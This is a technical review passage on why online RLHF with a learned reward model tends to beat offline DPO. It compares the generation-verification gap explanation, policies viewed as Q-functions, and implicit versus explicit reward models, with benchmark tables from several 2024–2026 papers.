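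A final possible explanation is that reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers trained three kinds of scorer on the same data: an ordinary reward model, a policy scored by its log-probabilities alone, and a DPO policy scored by its implicit reward. On held-out pairs from the same source, the ordinary reward model predicted the labels best and the DPO policy worst. The order was the same when each scorer was used to pick the best of many new summaries. The reward model therefore does have an advantage on unfamiliar text, but this explanation does not account for its advantage on familiar text.

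### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward model is easier to learn than a good policy. Judging a finished answer is often easier than producing one, which researchers call a *generation-verification gap*. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every cell and needs training examples that determine each of those choices.

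On this account, the reward model learns a relatively simple reward function, so RLHF searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. The number of preference pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching 2²⁰ simple rewards would require about a fifth as many pairs as searching 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

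Their Theorem 3.1 formalizes the restriction. Any subset of the reward models defines a set of policies, each optimal for some reward model in the subset. RLHF with the best-fitting reward model in the subset returns the maximum-likelihood policy in that set, provided the policy class contains the target and the subset contains the maximum-likelihood policy's implicit reward. A direct method restricted to the same policies would do equally well, but the only known practical way to impose the restriction is to learn the reward first.

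The paper acknowledges a difficulty with the counting argument. The reward model and the policy were networks of the same size, so there were as many candidate rewards as policies. The explanation must therefore also assume that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. Deep learning research has found a good deal of evidence for this tendency but has no agreed theory of it.

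#### Tests of the explanation

If summaries are easy to judge, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and that much larger ones did no better.

The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear when writing is no harder than judging. To make writing easier, the researchers asked for two-word summaries of at most five tokens. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. An online round then improved the offline DPO policy by at most about one point. The test used 6,000 posts, so the sampling error was about 0.6 points and an effect of the earlier size would have been obvious.

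One experiment made judging harder by replacing the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human reference. To score a summary this way, a model has to know the reference text, in which case it could also write that text itself. The online round did not improve the policy. A second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

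Both results matched the predictions, but each could have another cause. Two-word summaries limit how much one policy can outperform another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model never saw the reference, so it may have learned a poor reward, and inaccurate scores don't help any online method. The explanation also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited preference data, because the labels would determine the policy directly, but this remains untested. The observed gap showed no sign of shrinking as the data grew, which fits the explanation only if 92,900 pairs are still far too few.

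### Policies as Q-functions

The theorems that equate DPO with RLHF rely on a one-to-one match between rewards and policies. To explain how one could still be harder to learn than the other, Swamy and colleagues cite an observation from *From r to Q* (2024), a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues, that a language model trained by DPO behaves more like a Q-function than like a reward.

A Q-function, which also appeared in the definition of regret, scores a single next step by what can follow from it. In the version with an entropy bonus and no reference model, the value of adding token a to the text so far, s, is

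Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(y),

where the sum runs over every complete response y that begins with s followed by a. The best policy chooses each token with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′).

This is how a language model turns its raw outputs, or *logits*, into token probabilities, so the logits of the best policy are its Q-values, apart from a constant at each position.

In an invented example, a summary has two words. If the first is "Nervous", the two possible endings have rewards of 2 and 0. If it is "Beach", both endings have a reward of 1.5. The Q-values are ln(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13 for "Nervous" and ln(2e^1.5) ≈ 2.19 for "Beach", so the best policy begins with "Nervous" 48% of the time, even though the best summary starts that way. If the reward of the weaker "Nervous" ending rose from 0 to 1.5, that share would rise to 57%. The policy would have to change the probability of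 its first word because the reward for one possible second word changed.

A reward model would only have to change its score for that one summary. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum in these experiments, and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first token's Q-value sums over about 10²⁴⁴ continuations. Computing the Q-function from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem, but the policy then follows from the Q-function with one exponential and a normalisation. DPO fits the logits directly, so it has to learn a more complicated function than the reward from the preference labels. Very short summaries were a natural test because a single-token response has no continuations, so its Q-function is the reward itself.

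It is less clear how much this matters for a real model, because training starts from a network that already predicts text well and only has to learn how the preferences should change those predictions.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why a policy's implicit reward predicts preferences less well than an ordinary, or *explicit*, reward model. It rejects the idea that the implicit model does worse because it must also learn to generate good responses.

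Their first theorem concerns tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A policy's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses is at most exp(δ/β) times what it was under the reference model. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct response with probability 10⁻²⁰, the trained policy's implicit reward could separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly, yet the policy would produce a correct one with probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

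Researchers tested explicit and implicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is believed to be hard in general. Both reward models started from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and were trained to prefer valid routes. On new networks, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when used as a generator.

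Razin and colleagues instead blame the wording of the responses. They analyse how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of another response, with the network's internal vectors held fixed. In an explicit model, the score rises if that response's vector is more closely aligned with the preferred response's vector than with the rejected one's. These vectors largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response usually rises. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two responses share the same tokens. Raising the probability of one word leaves less for others that could fill the same place, so training that favours "Yes" can lower the score of "Sure".

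Single-token responses are the clearest case. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The implicit reward gap between them depends only on their two logits, and if the internal vectors are fixed, a training step changes only the output weights of those two tokens. The gap between "Sure" and "Nope" stays at zero, so the implicit model does no better than guessing on unseen words. An explicit model can still rank the new pair correctly if the vectors for "Yes" and "Sure" are close together.

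The effect also appeared when the researchers trained the whole network. They asked four small models whether they agreed with various statements, and trained on four hand-written ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always reversed the intended preference.

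With six models of one to eight billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models usually did better than implicit ones on ordinary held-out pairs and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. But the implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for these models.

#### Which explanation fits better

The two papers measured the same deficit in the implicit reward but explain it differently. The Hamiltonian result counts against Swamy and colleagues' explanation. If a policy is a poor judge because generation is complicated, the deficit should be large on a task where generation is extremely hard, but there was no deficit. The results on new subjects also fit poorly with the theory that explicit reward models do better because they learn a simpler function.

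The results for two-word summaries seem to count against an explanation based on wording alone, though one experiment of this kind can't decide the matter. Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns responses of one token, so competition between tokens should still hurt the implicit model when responses are very short. Yet online training brought almost no improvement on these summaries.

Differences in judging accuracy may also explain only part of online training's advantage. The Hamiltonian policy judged responses very accurately but generated useless ones, and Tang and colleagues found little correlation between the two abilities. Even if the implicit reward predicted preferences as well as an explicit one, offline DPO could still produce worse responses than online training. Razin and colleagues explain why explicit reward models judge more accurately. Swamy and colleagues also try to explain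 why online training produces better responses, and their explanation is plausible but not yet established.

### Fixed and fresh responses in one table

*Beyond RLHF* put four other methods through the same summarisation test as RLHF and its version with an entropy term. The table gives all six win rates against human-written summaries, in percent, and each policy's KL divergence from the reference model, in nats:

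| Method | Responses it trained on | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B | KL, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | 47.3 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Preference MLE | Fixed pairs | 49.1 | 31.4 | 59.0 | 24.2 |
| REBEL | Fresh samples | 71.0 | 25.7 | 82.5 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | Fresh samples | 73.8 | 28.4 | 83.9 | 29.1 |
| RLHF | Fresh samples | 72.0 | 24.9 | 82.0 | 24.4 |
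| Reverse KL (RLHF with entropy term) | Fresh samples | 73.0 | 25.9 | 84.0 | 24.1 |

The first two methods, which use fixed pairs, do much worse than the other four, which use fresh samples. The better of the first two trails the worst of the other four by 22 points at the smaller size and 23 at the larger. The four methods with fresh samples differ from one another by at most three points, although one uses a squared loss, one uses a cross-entropy and two use PPO. Standard deviations across three runs ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

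The loss and the source of the responses changed together in these experiments, so it is doubtful that the table shows that reward models outperform direct methods, or that distillation outperforms maximum likelihood. According to the appendix to *Beyond RLHF*, preference distillation used new responses generated by the current policy throughout training, as in REBEL, although it can in principle train on fixed pairs. Preference MLE also sampled from the policy, but only to estimate its KL penalty.

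The methods also differed in how much training they received. DPO and preference MLE made one pass through the preference data. The other four methods trained on a million samples, roughly 8.5 passes through the prompts, because the researchers couldn't reproduce published results for RLHF and REBEL in a single pass. Those runs took about two and a half days on four GPUs, about 20 times as long as DPO. The sampling temperature was also different, at 0.1 for DPO and preference MLE and 0.7 for the rest.

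The DPO baseline may also have been weak. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO on this task and found that a low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ helped a great deal. *Beyond RLHF* used a rate ten times as high. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Swamy and colleagues trained all the weights, while *Beyond RLHF* trained a small set of added weights, which often requires a higher rate. Still, the controlled experiment's gap of 10 to 12 points is a better estimate of the responses' contribution than the gap of more than 20 points here.

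Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the loss and the data more cleanly, and also found that fresh responses raised DPO's win rate more than soft labels did.

#### General chat

*Beyond RLHF* also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, with a publicly available reward model for the two methods that need one. Language models judged the results on three chat benchmarks:

| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
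|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 29.6 | 28.7 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 8.32 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Preference MLE | 8.30 | 53.2 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.5 | 46.9 | 41.9 |

The large divide does not appear in this comparison. Preference MLE, here with its KL penalty set to zero, beat REBEL on every measure, and preference distillation led only on the length-controlled score. DPO scored highest on MT-Bench and well above both reward-based methods on Arena Hard. The paper does not state how it sampled the responses for this comparison, so the result isn't direct evidence about fixed versus fresh data. It does show that using a reward model doesn't automatically give an advantage. The comparison did not include RLHF or the reverse KL method.

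### Differences among offline methods

Papers that introduce a new offline loss usually report that it beats DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight such methods under the same procedure. All eight started from the same fine-tuned model, and the researchers tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

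On Reddit summaries with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the starting model. DPO scored 91.2%, and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) scored lowest at 87.2%. On general chat with the same small model, again no method was clearly best.

With larger models, a difference did appear between two groups of algorithms, though not between individual ones. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) are *pairwise*, meaning their losses depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four are *pointwise*, meaning they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Arena Hard, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 19.0% and 21.5% with the pairwise methods and between 13.5% and 17.3% with the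 pointwise ones. A Mistral model of similar size showed the same separation on every measure. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the widest gap for the larger Llama model (p = 1/70, or 0.014).

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that models trained with pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. Much of the reported advantage of one pairwise loss over another seems to come from uneven tuning.

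This null result concerns only offline methods, since the study included no reinforcement learning and no fresh samples. But it limits how far the older summarisation results apply to newer models. When offline DPO already wins 91% of comparisons, no online method can lead it by 10 points on the same test. The wide gaps were measured on Pythia models, for which offline DPO won about half of its comparisons in *Beyond RLHF*. The judges and starting models differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but measuring the gap today would require a harder task.

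### Between offline and online

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies *semi-online* DPO, which falls between offline and online training. A copy of the policy generates the responses, and the training program syncs that copy with the latest policy every s steps. At s = 1, the responses always come from the latest policy. As s grows, training approaches the offline case. Iterative DPO is close to offline because it usually completes a full pass through the data between updates.

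Purely online training has to alternate between generating responses and updating the model at every step, which complicates the software and leaves hardware idle. With a larger s, a developer can generate and score responses in big batches. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins and cites the 2025 experiments as showing that this method is as effective as purely online training. In each round, the policy generates amino-acid sequences at a raised temperature for variety, several programs predict their properties, and DPO trains the policy for several steps on the resulting pairs.

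Swamy and colleagues used a single batch, which is also close to the offline end of this scale, but still found a lead of 10 to 12 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing other models' responses with the policy's own, and less from constantly refreshing them.

### Training recipes

Developers' choices roughly match these results. In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that the makers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and used it for online feedback, citing technical reports on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, among others. They added that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned through reinforcement learning on their own samples. Lambert's observation that leading developers still use direct methods is compatible with this, because a developer can use DPO at one stage and reinforcement learning at another.

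Reasoning models are weaker evidence about preference data than they may appear. When a program can check whether an answer is correct, every new sample adds information, unlike a sample scored by a learned reward model. Tang and colleagues note that online training has a clear advantage when the true reward is available.
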